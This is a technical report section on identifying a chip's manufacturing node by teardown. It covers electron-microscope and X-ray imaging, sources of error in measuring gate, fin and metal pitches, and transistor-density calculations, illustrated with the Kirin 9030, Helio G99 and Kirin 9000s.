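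These demands are small compared with those of full circuit extraction, which reconstructs what the chip's circuit does. In *CRESS*, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) distinguish extraction from technology analysis, which examines how the chip was manufactured. For technology analysis, a cross-section shows the node, materials and dimensions. Extraction requires the laboratory to strip the die layer by layer and take up to 1,000 images at a time. Software then stitches the images together and traces the wires and cells.

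In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues timed SEM scans of four chips made on processes from 90 nm to 28 nm. They were looking for altered logic cells and needed to image only the lowest layer. They milled into each package, etched away the silicon from the back and scanned what was left. The scans took between 23 and 53 hours per chip, for areas of about 1 to 2 mm².

Scanning 0.96 mm² of the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about two and a half years to scan one layer of a 600 mm² AI die, and a 7 nm-class die would take longer because smaller cells need finer images. The scan of the 28 nm chip was the least reliable, missing three of the six cells that the researchers had marked as replaced. A node teardown can tolerate such errors because it needs only a few typical cells.

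Published research on circuit extraction mostly covers older chips. Among 40 papers that stated which node they examined, Karadağ and colleagues found only four that covered FinFET processes. An inspector would therefore find more relevant experience at commercial teardown laboratories than in most university groups.

### X-ray imaging with less cutting

A TEM slice shows the chip from one direction, which the analyst has to choose before cutting. X-rays can penetrate a much thicker sample, so one scan can record a whole block of circuitry. A computer can then display a section through that block in any direction. In principle, a single scan could replace both the cut across the fins and the cut across the gates.

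Ptychography gives the sharpest results. It doesn't use a lens, because no existing X-ray lens can focus finely enough. A narrow beam passes through a spot on the sample, and a detector behind the sample records the pattern of scattered X-rays. The sample then moves by less than the width of the beam, so the next spot overlaps the first, and the detector records another pattern. After many steps, an algorithm finds an image that accounts for all the patterns. In ptychographic tomography, researchers repeat the process from many angles and combine the images into a three-dimensional model.

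A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of about 15 nm in 2017, on a piece of an Intel processor with 22 nm FinFETs. It then made little progress for years because the X-ray beam wobbled slightly and blurred the long exposures. The team eventually solved this by taking many short exposures at each spot, sorting them by the position of the beam and adding together those that matched. This improved the resolution to 4 nm on a sample made on a 7 nm process, which eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record* identifies as a piece of an AMD processor. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

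The X-rays leave the sample intact, but the researchers had to cut it out of the chip with a focused ion beam. The piece had to be less than 5 µm wide, because a flat chip would block the X-rays when it turned edge-on. Laminography avoids the need for cutting by tilting the axis of rotation so that the beam never travels along the length of the chip. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021) describe an instrument that can scan a large area coarsely and then zoom in on part of it. They tested it on a 16 nm FinFET chip, which only needed its silicon polished down to 20 µm.

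The instrument accepts chips of up to 1.2 cm by 1.2 cm, or 144 mm². A die the size of the Kirin 9030 might just fit, but a 600 mm² AI die would have to be cut first.

All of these scans used a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a building that produces extremely bright X-rays. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes another synchrotron scan, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Fonseca and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a modified SEM instead of a synchrotron. Its electron beam produces X-rays by striking a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample.

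| Scan | Process | Region | Finest detail | Scan time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomography, Paul Scherrer Institute | 7 nm | Piece under 5 µm wide | 4 nm | 40 hours | Piece cut out with an ion beam |
| Tomography, *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography* | 16 nm | 25 × 93 × 4 µm | 14 nm (size of one 3D pixel) | 12.5 hours | Small, thin sample |
| Laminography overview, Holler and colleagues | 16 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 500 nm | 30 hours | Silicon polished to 20 µm |
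| Laminography close-up, Holler and colleagues | 16 nm | Circle 40 µm across | 19 nm | 60 hours | Same chip, no further preparation |
| Tomography without a synchrotron, Fonseca and colleagues | 130 nm | About 1,200 µm³ | 75–80 nm | Just over 10 hours | Thinned to about 12 µm |

For establishing a node, resolution matters more than the size of the imaged region, since even the smallest of these samples contains many logic cells. At N6's M2 pitch of 40 nm, each wire and each gap is about 20 nm wide. The 4 nm scan can separate such wires clearly, while the 19 nm resolution of the close-up is about the coarsest that would work. The scan made without a synchrotron couldn't distinguish one gate from the next, because its resolution is coarser than N6's gate pitch.

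Processing the data can take longer than scanning the chip. The team that used the Argonne data needed about 362 hours on eight graphics processors to turn the scattering patterns into flat images, and then still had to assemble the three-dimensional model. A node test would probably require less work, because the team wanted an especially careful reconstruction as a standard for judging faster methods.

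Brighter X-ray sources should shorten the scans. Physics Today reported that an upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron could, in theory, reduce the 40-hour scan to an hour. Holler and colleagues calculated that a combination of improvements could make the useful part of the beam 10,000 times stronger. That would allow a scan of a square millimetre at 50 nm resolution in under 30 hours. Such a scan would help map a chip, but its resolution would still be too coarse for 7 nm-class wiring.

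More recent work has focused on speed and on handling imperfect data. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. It proposes collecting less data by taking advantage of a chip's flat layers.

Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, fit a three-dimensional model directly to the scattering patterns instead of first reconstructing a flat image for each angle. They tested this on a commercial microchip they had scanned at a synchrotron in Hamburg. Small errors in the recorded position of the sample had made the conventional reconstruction unusable, but the new method recovered the chip's structure.

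The laboratory instrument has improved quickly too. Fonseca and colleagues previously needed about 240 hours to scan the same region, and they estimate that a scan of comparable quality would now take less than two hours. The instrument would need several times finer resolution to measure a 7 nm-class chip.

Until then, an inspector who wants to use X-rays needs time at one of the world's few suitable synchrotrons. Huang points out that many strangers handle a chip sent away for scanning, and any of them could tamper with it or swap it. In a dispute between states, the parties would have to agree on the scan and guard the sample in transit. Electron microscopes are much more common, so the parties could more easily have the sections made at a laboratory that both sides can watch.

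## Measuring gate pitch, metal pitch, cell height and memory cells

A cross-section image gives distances in pixels. The analyst has to decide where each fin, gate or wire begins, count the pixels to the next one and convert the count to nanometres. An error of a few nanometres can matter, since the logic cells of TSMC's N6 and SMIC's N+3 differ in height by only 12 nm. A chip repeats the same structures many times, which helps the analyst reduce some errors and notice others.

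### Why a pitch is more reliable than a width

In an SEM image, the edges of a structure look brighter than its flat surfaces. The true edge lies somewhere within this bright band. *Converting a superseded Raith electron beam pattern generator* (2026) describes software that takes a single row of pixels, fits an S-shaped curve to the brightness on each side of a line and places the edge at the top of the curve. Another program might choose the halfway point and report a slightly different line width. Noise makes the edge harder to place, and *SegSEM* (2026) lists noise and ambiguous edges among the main obstacles to tracing outlines in SEM images.

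Suppose an analyst places every edge 2 nm too far out. A wire that is 22 nm wide then appears to be 26 nm wide, an error of 18%. But the distance from the left edge of one wire to the left edge of the next doesn't change, because both edges have moved 2 nm to the left. Any error that is the same for every line cancels out of the pitch but is counted twice in the width.

Width also depends on where the analyst measures it. In the Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone processor made on N+3, Ahmad and Wagner found that the M0 wires are visibly narrower at the bottom than at the top. The pitch of such wires, however, is the same at any height.

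Two careful readings of the same width can differ by more than two pixels, even when the microscope's scale is perfect. In *Deep Learning-based Automated Measurement Method for Cross-sectional SEM Images in Semiconductor Devices*, Okuyama and Ohmori (2020), working at Hitachi, measured trenches etched in silicon by hand and with software, using images in which one pixel covered about 1 nm. For one sample, the width at the top of the mask was 75.9 nm by hand and 78.4 nm by software, and the width at its base was 123.0 nm by hand and 125.2 nm by software. The other three dimensions, two of them vertical, agreed to within 0.5 nm.

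Measuring across many repeats reduces the error further. One of Ahmad and Wagner's close-ups, 562.5 nm wide, has room for ten gates. The distance from the first to the tenth is nine pitches, or 513 nm if each is 57 nm. If the analyst misplaces the two ends by 1 nm in opposite directions, the total is off by 2 nm, but the average pitch is off by only about 0.2 nm. The same mistake over a single pitch would put it off by the full 2 nm, or 3.5%.

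The number of repeats measured matters when the factory has used multi-patterning, which prints lines more finely than one exposure allows. In the usual version, the factory prints a coarse set of temporary lines, coats their sides and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two coatings behind, so the pitch halves. Repeating the process reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original. If the temporary lines are slightly too wide or too narrow, the final spacings alternate between larger and smaller. The analyst should therefore average over an even number of pitches after double patterning and a multiple of four after quadruple patterning. Otherwise, the result will depend on where the count starts.

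### Finding a ruler small enough

Averaging doesn't correct an error in the scale, because a 2% scale error makes every distance in the image 2% too long or too short. The usual check is to photograph an object with known spacings. Bertness, in *Dimensional Measurement of Nanostructures with Scanning Electron Microscopy*, describes how to do this with Reference Material 8820, a 20 mm square silicon chip with patterns of many different pitches, supplied by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST lists the spacings as reference values, not certified ones, partly because it has not fully evaluated their uncertainty. *Traceable measurements using a metrology scanning electron microscope* describes an SEM that NIST developed for more exact work, which tracks the sample's position with laser interferometers.

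Short distances are the hardest to certify. Fu, Vorburger and Ballard (1996) reported in *Calibration of Scanning Electron Microscope Magnification Standards SRM-484* that an older NIST standard had an uncertainty of about 4% for spacings of 0.5 µm but 0.5% for spacings of 50 µm, both at two standard deviations. An error of 4% in the height of an N6 cell would be almost 10 nm, nearly the whole difference in cell height between N6 and N+3. Newer standards have smaller uncertainties. ProSciTech's *CDMS‐ 1T, 2mm ‐ 1µm, Traceable* lists 0.35% at three standard deviations, which would be 0.2 nm on a gate pitch of 57 nm. These figures cover only the standard and don't include the analyst's own errors.

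The finest spacing on the ProSciTech standard is 1 µm, which doesn't fit in an image 562.5 nm wide. An analyst using this standard has to calibrate the microscope at a lower magnification and assume that the scale still holds at the higher one.

A TEM image can avoid this problem because the chip's own silicon crystal provides a scale. The crystal's basic unit is a cube with sides of 0.5431 nm. In the usual orientation of wafer and fins, the planes of atoms at right angles to a fin are 0.192 nm apart, so a gate pitch of 57 nm spans about 297 of them. Miscounting by one plane would cause an error of only 0.3%.

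The silicon's crystal planes are visible only at high magnification. At two pixels per plane, an image 562.5 nm wide would need nearly 6,000 pixels across, more than many microscope cameras record. The analyst can instead take a closer image of the silicon beneath the fins, work out the scale from the spacing of the planes and apply it to the wider image. The silicon around the transistors is less suitable because manufacturers often strain the crystal there to make the transistors faster.

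Another option is to measure a second chip whose process is already known, using the same instrument and settings. Any error in scale then affects both chips equally and cancels out in the comparison. In their work on detecting counterfeit chips, Lippmann, Ludwig and colleagues consider physical inspection and comparison with a known genuine sample the most effective way to identify the major supply-chain threats. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown similarly uses the Helio G99, an N6 chip, as a reference. Even if their scale were off by 2%, they could still conclude that N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch.

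### Correcting for a tilted cut

A cut that crosses the lines at an angle makes them look too far apart. If the cut is rotated by an angle θ from the perpendicular, then

apparent pitch = true pitch ÷ cos θ

A rotation of 5° adds 0.4% to the measured pitch and one of 10° adds 1.5%, which would make a 240 nm cell appear 3.7 nm taller. The error always increases the measurement, so averaging several cuts won't remove it.

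A badly rotated cut is usually visible in the image. If a cut across the fins is meant to stay inside one gate, a 5° rotation shifts it sideways by 49 nm, most of a gate pitch, over a width of 562.5 nm. The left side of the image would then show the gate wrapped around the fins, and the right side the material between two gates. If the same gate is visible all the way across, the rotation is at most a degree or two and the error in pitch is below 0.1%.

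Viewing the cut face at an angle causes a different distortion. In many instruments that combine an ion beam with an SEM, the two beams are 52° apart, so the SEM images the freshly cut face from above and vertical distances shrink to 79% of their true length. A fin 50 nm high would appear to be 39 nm high until the analyst corrected for the angle. Pitches are unaffected because they run horizontally across the face. Cell height does too, despite its name, which comes from the designer's view of the chip from above. The supplier Ted Pella warns in *SEM Magnification Calibration and Stage Micrometer MRS-4* that the calibration sample must also be perpendicular to the beam to avoid this foreshortening.

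### The Kirin 9030 and the Helio G99

Ahmad and Wagner made TEM cross-sections of both chips in both directions. The table separates what they measured from what they calculated or estimated. "6T" and "8T" are SRAM cells with six and eight transistors.

| Dimension | Kirin 9030 (SMIC N+3) | Helio G99 (TSMC N6) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | Measured |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm | Measured |
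| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | Measured |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm | Measured for N+3, approximate for N6 |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm | Measured for N+3; for N6, follows from one M1 wire per gate |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | 40 nm nominal | Measured for N+3; the reading for N6 was about 43 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | About 40 nm | Measured for N+3, approximate for N6 |
| 8T SRAM bitcell | 406 nm tall, 0.0463 µm² | – | Height measured, area calculated |
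| 6T high-current bitcell | 292 nm tall, 0.0337 µm² | – | Estimated |
| 6T high-density bitcell | 228 nm tall, 0.0260 µm² | – | Estimated |

The measured values for N+3 are consistent with each other, which is some evidence that none of them is far off. Three M1 pitches of 38 nm make 114 nm, exactly two gate pitches. The fins give an independent check on cell height. They come in pairs, with about 32 nm between the two fins of a pair and alternately 78 and 88 nm between neighboring pairs. One cell contains two pairs and one gap of each size, so its height should be 32 + 78 + 32 + 88 = 230 nm. The measured height is 228 nm, less than 1% different.

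The M0 wires allow a similar check. Each row of cells shares its two 55 nm power rails with the neighbouring rows, so half of each rail, or 55 nm in total, counts toward the row's height. Five thinner wires run between the rails, leaving six gaps. The wires and five of the gaps take up five pitches of 32.5 nm, or 162.5 nm. With the 55 nm for the rails, that leaves 10.5 nm of the 228 nm row height for the sixth gap. If every gap is 10.5 nm, each wire is 22 nm wide, which is within the range of 21.5 to 24 nm that Ahmad and Wagner measured.

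Such checks can't detect an error in scale, because a uniformly stretched image would pass them all. The comparison with N6 is more useful for that. Its fin pitch was measured at 34 nm, although the high-density version of TSMC's N7 is generally listed at 33 nm and N6 was not supposed to change the pitches. The 34 nm reading was stable across the sampled region, and Ahmad and Wagner did not investigate it further. Either a 3% scale error in that one image or a real difference in the chip would explain it. In both cases, the 1 nm discrepancy on a well-known process is a sensible minimum for the uncertainty of any single fin pitch in the table.

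Fin width is even harder to measure. Judging by the rounding of the fin tops, the fins are about 6.4 nm wide in N6 and 5.4 nm wide in N+3. The measured ratios of height to width, 7.8 for N6 and 9.5 for N+3, imply that both fins are about 50 nm high. The difference in width is about 1 nm, which is less than the difference between the manual and automatic readings of the mask widths in Okuyama and Ohmori's sample. Ahmad and Wagner treat the difference between the chips as more trustworthy than the absolute figures, which is reasonable if they placed the edges in the same way in both images. The difference would still be a weak basis for telling one process from another.

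### Measuring the memory cells

Ahmad and Wagner directly measured only one SRAM cell in the Kirin, which they had cut by accident in the graphics unit. It has eight transistors instead of the usual six. Reading a six-transistor cell slightly disturbs the stored bit, and the two extra transistors avoid this by providing a separate read path.

The analyst calculates a bitcell's area by multiplying its height by its width. The height, 406 nm, comes from the cut across the fins. The width is two gate pitches, or 114 nm, so the area is 0.0463 µm².

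The high-density six-transistor cell, in which every transistor has one fin, would be the most useful for comparing processes. Foundries commonly quote its area, and designers use it for the largest caches. Ahmad and Wagner estimated its height at 228 nm, which gives an area of 0.0260 µm², slightly below that of TSMC's cell. They also estimated the size of a high-current version with two fins in four of its six transistors. Multiplying its published height of 292 nm by 114 nm gives 0.0333 µm², about 1% less than the published area of 0.0337 µm².

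Die photographs provide a rough test of these estimates. One 128 KiB array in the Kirin's system-level cache covers 0.0392 mm², or 0.0374 µm² per bit. That area includes the circuits that select and read the cells, so the bitcell must be smaller, which rules out the eight-transistor cell at 0.0463 µm². The high-current cell would fill 90% of the array, leaving little room for the other circuits, while the high-density cell would fill 70%. The photograph therefore suggests that the cache uses the high-density cell, but it can't confirm that the cell's area is 0.0260 µm², because a cell of 0.0280 µm² would fill 75% of the array and be just as plausible.

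Ahmad and Wagner give the high-density cell's share as 66% instead of 70%. They seem to have divided a figure in binary megabits (1,048,576 bits each) by one in decimal megabits. The 5% error is harmless here, but it is as large as the difference in cell height between N+3 and N6.

### What went wrong and how to avoid it

N6's M2 wires have a nominal pitch of 40 nm, but Ahmad and Wagner measured about 43 nm, which they attribute to sparse wiring. Fins and gates repeat whether or not the circuit needs them, but M2 wires are placed only where there is a signal to carry, so some positions stay empty. For example, 14 pitches of 40 nm span 560 nm, about the width of a close-up. If one wire in that span is missing and the analyst divides by 13 instead of 14, the result is 43 nm.

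The analyst can avoid this error by listing the individual spacings before averaging them. A missing wire appears as a spacing of 80 nm among several of 40 nm, and the analyst can count it as two pitches. If the wiring is too sparse to show the basic spacing, the laboratory needs another cut through a more densely wired part of the die. Ahmad and Wagner could recognise the error because TSMC's pitch was already known. It would have been hard to notice on an unfamiliar process, which is another reason to measure a reference chip.

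The misplaced cut in the graphics unit also helped explain how SMIC makes its fins. The logic cells alone suggested that SMIC prints temporary lines at two alternating pitches, 110 and 120 nm, and then halves them, which Ahmad and Wagner considered possible but unusual. The memory cells have a longer and more complicated pattern of fins, and since logic and memory on the same die should share one grid, the explanation had to fit both. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC prints lines at a single pitch of 128 nm and divides it by four, which gives a fin every 32 nm.

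That explanation is simpler, but it is still an inference. The gaps of 78 and 88 nm between pairs of fins aren't whole multiples of 32 nm, so some fins must sit off an even grid. The measured distances don't depend on which explanation is right. A teardown report should separate measurements from inferences about manufacturing, because an inspector can check a fin pitch with another cut but needs the foundry's records to check a manufacturing sequence.

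The number of cuts limits other findings. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of logic cells in the Kirin, with two fins per transistor, whereas TSMC offers both two-fin and three-fin libraries for N6. The logic they describe came from the three types of processor core, so these cuts would have missed any taller cells Huawei used in other blocks. An inspector could reasonably report that the processor cores contain 228 nm cells, but would need more cuts to rule out logic cells of other heights elsewhere on the die.

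In the upper wiring, Ahmad and Wagner found pitches of 80 to 82 nm in M4 to M6, 128 nm in M7 to M10 and 148 nm in M11, but they note that denser areas might contain finer wires. These layers are less useful for establishing a node because designers choose them to suit the product. The Helio G99, for example, has a pitch of 850 nm at M9, although its lower layers belong to the same class as the Kirin's.

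### Why the smallest pitch misleads

Ranking chips by their smallest metal pitch alone can put a less advanced chip ahead of a much more advanced one. The Kirin, made on N+3, has a smallest metal pitch, at M0, of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm for Intel's Panther Lake processors, made on 18A. Yet Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's transistor density 38% below that of the densest 18A cells.

M0 wires only connect points inside a cell. Making them finer doesn't by itself make the cell shorter or narrower. N+3's M0 pitch is 19% smaller than N6's, but its cells are only 5% shorter and its gate pitch is the same. SMIC used most of the space saved to fit five wires between the power rails, where TSMC has four.

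Intel's 18A also delivers power to the transistors from the back of the chip, so the front wiring, including M0, needs to carry only signals. In N+3, one power rail and the gap beside it take up about 65 nm of every 228 nm row. Removing the rails from the front frees that space, so the remaining wires can be farther apart.

Intel's 18A process supports a 32 nm pitch, tighter than the product's 36 nm. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the product has a looser pitch because Intel relied heavily on its larger, faster cells. Those cells are also less dense, so the 38% figure overstates the difference between the two products. Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply a gap of about 30% against the larger 18A cells, which is still a large lead for the chip with the coarser wires.

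### Measuring with software

Okuyama and Ohmori report that an expert typically needs 10 to 15 minutes to measure one cross-section image by hand. Their software found the repeating units in an image, assigned each pixel to a material and calculated the dimensions from the boundaries, all within several seconds. They had 123 images of simple trenches and kept 13 for the final test.

Other groups report similar accuracy on similarly simple structures. *Automated extraction of critical dimension from SEM with Weave* reports results within 4 nm, or 5%, of human measurements, at about 45 seconds per image. Nanowerk (2026) describes a model trained on 1,000 images of deep etched trenches, whose error averaged 3.65% across the dimensions it extracted. On a cell 240 nm tall, 3.65% would be almost 9 nm, too large an error to tell N6 from N+3. But most of the dimensions in that work are widths, depths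 and angles, and software should measure pitches more accurately than those, for the same reasons that people do.

Finished chips are harder than test trenches because one image contains many materials and layers. In *Boundary Enhanced Semantic Segmentation for High Resolution Electron Microscope Images*, Pollach, Schiegg and colleagues trained a neural network to divide SEM cross-sections of chips into seven classes, including metal, silicon substrate and polysilicon, the traditional gate material. They had only 40 labelled images because an expert has to mark each one pixel by pixel.

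Their network achieved an average Dice score of 0.907, where 1 means that the software's regions match the expert's exactly. Its mean intersection over union, a stricter measure, was only 0.42. For a single region, a Dice score of 0.907 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.83, so the network probably did well on the common classes and badly on the rare ones. Background and substrate made up about two thirds of all pixels, and polysilicon, the gate material, made up 0.5%. A network can therefore score well overall and still miss the gates, whose pitch an inspector needs to measure.

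The images were also much coarser than a 7 nm-class chip requires. The narrowest covered 4 µm, and Pollach and colleagues reduced every image to 224 pixels across, so each pixel covered about 18 nm at best. At that scale, a gate pitch of 57 nm would cover about three pixels, and an M0 pitch of 32.5 nm fewer than two.

Two later projects, also aimed at detecting counterfeit chips, measured structures as well as outlining them. In a 2023 book chapter, Purice, Ludwig and Lenz used a series of neural networks to outline the structures, then grouped the results to extract the dimensions that characterise a process. They describe the deviations as "close to acceptable levels" under industry standards, which implies that the method did not quite meet those standards. *Counterfeit Detection by Semiconductor Process Technology Inspection* (2023) compared extracted dimensions with those of the expected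 process and judged all seven test samples correctly. With so few samples, even a method that is right two times in three would have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

Differences between laboratories are a further obstacle. Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) write that analysts who trace a chip's circuits often hand-label some images from every layer of every chip and retrain or adjust their software each time. However, Eurofins EAG Laboratories, a commercial testing laboratory, says in *Automatic Critical Dimension Measurements Enabled by Deep Learning* (2024) that it needs to compile a full training set only once and can add smaller sets as its customers' samples change. That may work for a laboratory that sees many similar chips. *Wavelet-Augmented Vision Transformers for High-Resolution, Low-Data-Regime Segmentation of Semiconductor Structures* (2025) tries to reduce the need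 for labels by first training a network on unlabelled images.

An inspector checking one chip has little need for software's speed, because an expert could measure a dozen images by hand in two or three hours, far less time than it takes to prepare the samples. The stronger reason to use software is that it places every edge by the same rule, so two laboratories that run the same program on the same images will get the same numbers. If the parties to a dispute agreed on the program in advance and kept the images, either side could repeat the measurement without opening another chip.

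## Turning the measurements into a node class

SMIC's N+3 process has the same gate pitch as TSMC's N6 but shorter cells, and it differs from SMIC's N+2 in both dimensions. To compare such processes, analysts combine gate pitch and cell height into one figure for transistor density and look for known processes with similar figures. The calculation is short, but it requires facts about the cells that can't be worked out from the two dimensions.

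### From two dimensions to a density

Bohr's density measure gives a weight of 60% to a two-input NAND gate and 40% to a scan flip-flop, so the analyst needs the area of both cells. The usual widths, which appear in Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, are three gate pitches for the NAND gate, with its four transistors, and 19 for the flip-flop, with 32. If G is the gate pitch and H is the cell height, then

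density = 0.6 × 4 ÷ (3 × G × H) + 0.4 × 32 ÷ (19 × G × H) = 1.474 ÷ (G × H)

If both dimensions are in nanometres, multiplying the formula's result by a million gives the density in millions of transistors per square millimetre. N6 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm. Their product is 13,680 nm², for which the formula gives a density of 107.7 million. The same calculation gives 113.4 million for N+3 (57 by 228 nm) and 92.8 million for N+2 (63 by 252 nm).

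The NAND gate alone would put N6 at about 97 million. The flip-flop raises the figure because a cell needs only one extra gate pitch to separate it from its neighbour, however many transistors it contains.

That extra pitch depends on the process. N6 and SMIC's 7 nm-class processes use a single diffusion break, which isolates neighbouring cells within the width of one gate pitch. TSMC's original N7 used a double diffusion break, with two non-switching dummy gates, which makes every cell one pitch wider. The NAND gate is then four pitches wide and the flip-flop 20, and the constant in the formula falls from 1.474 to 1.240. N7's dense cells have the same gate pitch and height as N6's, but N7's density is 90.6 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6.

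*Intel Manufacturing Day* (Jones, 2017) describes the same change at Intel, which credited it with a scaling benefit of about 20%. Gate pitch doesn't show this benefit, so the analyst has to check whether one or two gate positions separate neighboring cells in a row. Getting this wrong would change the calculated density by up to 19%, far more than a careful analyst's error in measuring the pitches.

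The flip-flop is the weakest part of the formula. Its width of 19 pitches comes from an Intel cell, and Angstronomics acknowledges that the width and transistor count of large cells may vary between processes. For Intel's 10 nm process, at 54 by 272 nm, the formula gives 100.3 million transistors per mm², close to Intel's own figure of 100.8 million. But SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic* (2018), a presentation comparing the major foundries, assumes 36 transistors in the flip-flop instead of 32. If the width stays the same, that raises the constant to 1.558 and every density by almost 6%.

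Such a difference can reverse a comparison. In *Chinese semiconductor industry*, defence forum users huemens and hvpc discuss a table that lists TSMC's N7+ at 113.9 million. N7+ has the same gate pitch, cell height and single break as N6, and the formula gives exactly 113.9 million for those dimensions with 36 transistors. Comparing that figure with 113.4 million for N+3 would suggest that TSMC's process is slightly denser. With 32 transistors for both, SMIC's is 5% denser.

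### Which differences survive measurement error

If an analyst measures both the gate pitch and the cell height 1% too large, the density comes out 2% too low. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel on average, and the typical density error is about 1.4%.

N+3 is 22% denser than N+2, and measurement errors of 1% hardly affect that. In the worst case, N+3 would be at 111.2 million and N+2 at 94.7 million. The two densities would be equal only if the analyst got all four dimensions wrong by 5% in the least favourable directions. This margin matters because different laboratories measured the two processes, so the comparison can't rely on a shared scale error cancelling out.

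The 5% gap between N6 and N+3 is much more fragile. With 1% errors, N+3 could appear as low as 111.2 million and N6 as high as 109.9 million, so the order still holds, but 1.3% errors would be enough to erase it. Ahmad and Wagner examined both chips in the same project, which helps. The chips have equal gate pitches, so the ranking depends on a 12 nm difference in cell height.

The density comparison also depends on the flip-flops, which Ahmad and Wagner's published measurements don't cover. If SMIC's flip-flops were 20 gate pitches wide and TSMC's were 18, the densities would be 110.8 and 110.5 million. That difference in width is plausible because N+3 has three M1 wires for every two gates, while N6 has one per gate, and the wiring affects how tightly a designer can lay out a large cell. An inspector could safely report that N+3 is denser than N+2, but should treat N+3 and N6 as equally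 dense unless someone also measures their flip-flops.

### Why a finished chip has a different density

The formula describes logic cells packed edge to edge. A real die also contains memory, which is denser than logic, and analogue circuits, whose density makers seldom disclose. WikiChip adds that designers space out the fastest circuits to avoid hot spots. They also leave a margin between logic and SRAM, according to Angstronomics.

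Chips from TSMC's N5 family show how far the results can differ. For N5's dense logic cells, the formula gives 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre. Apple's A14 has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², an average of 134 million per square millimetre. Huawei's Kirin 9000 has 15.3 billion on 105 mm², or 146 million. Angstronomics puts the average for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, at about 92 million. Phone processors have tended to be close to the formula's figure, which Angstronomics regards as a coincidence.

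An estimated density can't be converted into a chip's transistor count either. In the forum thread, huemens multiplied the area of the Kirin 9000s by an estimated density and got 11.1 to 11.5 billion transistors. The older Kirin 9000 had 15.3 billion, so huemens inferred that Huawei must have greatly improved its processor cores. The other user, hvpc, replied that the formula is only for comparing processes and can't give the number of transistors on a particular chip.

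Makers may also count transistors in their own ways. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, puts the Kirin 9030 Pro's density at about 155 million transistors per square millimetre, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is 37% above the formula's result for N+3.

Memory probably can't explain the difference. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a high-density SRAM cell on N+3 measures 0.0260 µm². Each cell holds six transistors, so the density is 231 million per square millimetre. Even with perfectly packed memory and logic, SRAM cells would have to cover about 35% of the die to raise the average to 155 million. But the memory arrays in the system-level cache, the shared processor cache and the fastest core's private cache add up to only about 9 mm² of a 140 mm² die, or about 6%. The graphics and AI units contain more memory, but hardly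 enough to close the gap. Huawei is therefore probably using a different definition of density, and an inspector shouldn't compare its figure with one from a teardown.

### How TechInsights classified the Kirin 9000s

The Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, is the best-known case of a node established by teardown. TSMC had made the earlier Kirin 9000 on N5, so analysts had to work out both who made the new chip and how advanced its process was. TechInsights used identifying features on the die to attribute the chip to SMIC, then narrowed down the node in two steps.

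The first laboratory results showed that the process was more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm process, but that its critical dimensions were larger than those TechInsights had seen in 5 nm chips. This ruled out SMIC's 14 nm process and a renamed N5 chip, but the process could still be either 10 nm or 7 nm. TechInsights then measured the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the pitches of the lower metal layers. It concluded that the die had 7 nm features and identified the process as N+2.

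TechInsights' public announcement gives no values for these pitches. The most direct public source is hvpc's summary of the paid TechInsights report, which lists a fin pitch of 33 nm, a gate pitch of 63 nm, an M2 pitch of 42 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. The last two are consistent, since six tracks of 42 nm make 252 nm. Ahmad and Wagner give the same cell height, and their percentages imply the same gate pitch. But their own teardown covered N+3, so their N+2 figures may come from the same report rather than confirm it independently.

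These dimensions are clearly too large for 5 nm. Angstronomics measured N5's dense cells at a gate pitch of 51 nm, a cell height of 210 nm and an M2 pitch of 35 nm. The Kirin's gate pitch is 24% larger, and its cell height and M2 pitch are each 20% larger.

Telling 7 nm from 10 nm is harder. The Kirin's gate pitch of 63 nm is closer to the 64 nm of TSMC's 10 nm process than to the 57 nm of N7. The decisive evidence is its short cell and single diffusion break, which give a density of 92.8 million transistors per mm², slightly above N7's 90.6 million. TechInsights' public account mentions only the pitches, which alone would have made a weaker case.

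The forum thread gives a higher density for N+2, "est. <104". hvpc started from 89 million for N+1 and added about 15% for the finer dimensions. But in hvpc's own table both processes have the same gate pitch, and N+2's cell is only 12 nm shorter. Those dimensions support an increase of 5%, which brings the estimate back to about 93 million.

Reference figures can be wrong too. TSMC published few dimensions for N5, so analysts multiplied N7's density by the improvement TSMC advertised and got about 171 million transistors per square millimeter. When Angstronomics measured electron microscope images of an Apple A15, the density formula gave 137.6 million. TSMC had based its claim on layouts of an Arm processor core, and a designer can make such a core larger or smaller on the same process. TechInsights avoided this error by comparing the Kirin with 5 nm chips it had examined itself.

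The Kirin 9000s also has two published die areas, both from TechInsights' work. TechInsights announced 107 mm², while other accounts give about 110.8 mm². In a passage quoted in the forum thread, its paid report gives 10.50 by 10.23 mm, or 107.4 mm², inside the die seal, a protective ring around the circuits. The full piece of silicon measures 10.66 by 10.39 mm, or 110.8 mm², because it includes a narrow margin outside the ring. The choice doesn't affect the node, but it changes the area by 3%, so a cap on silicon area would have to specify which measurement applies.

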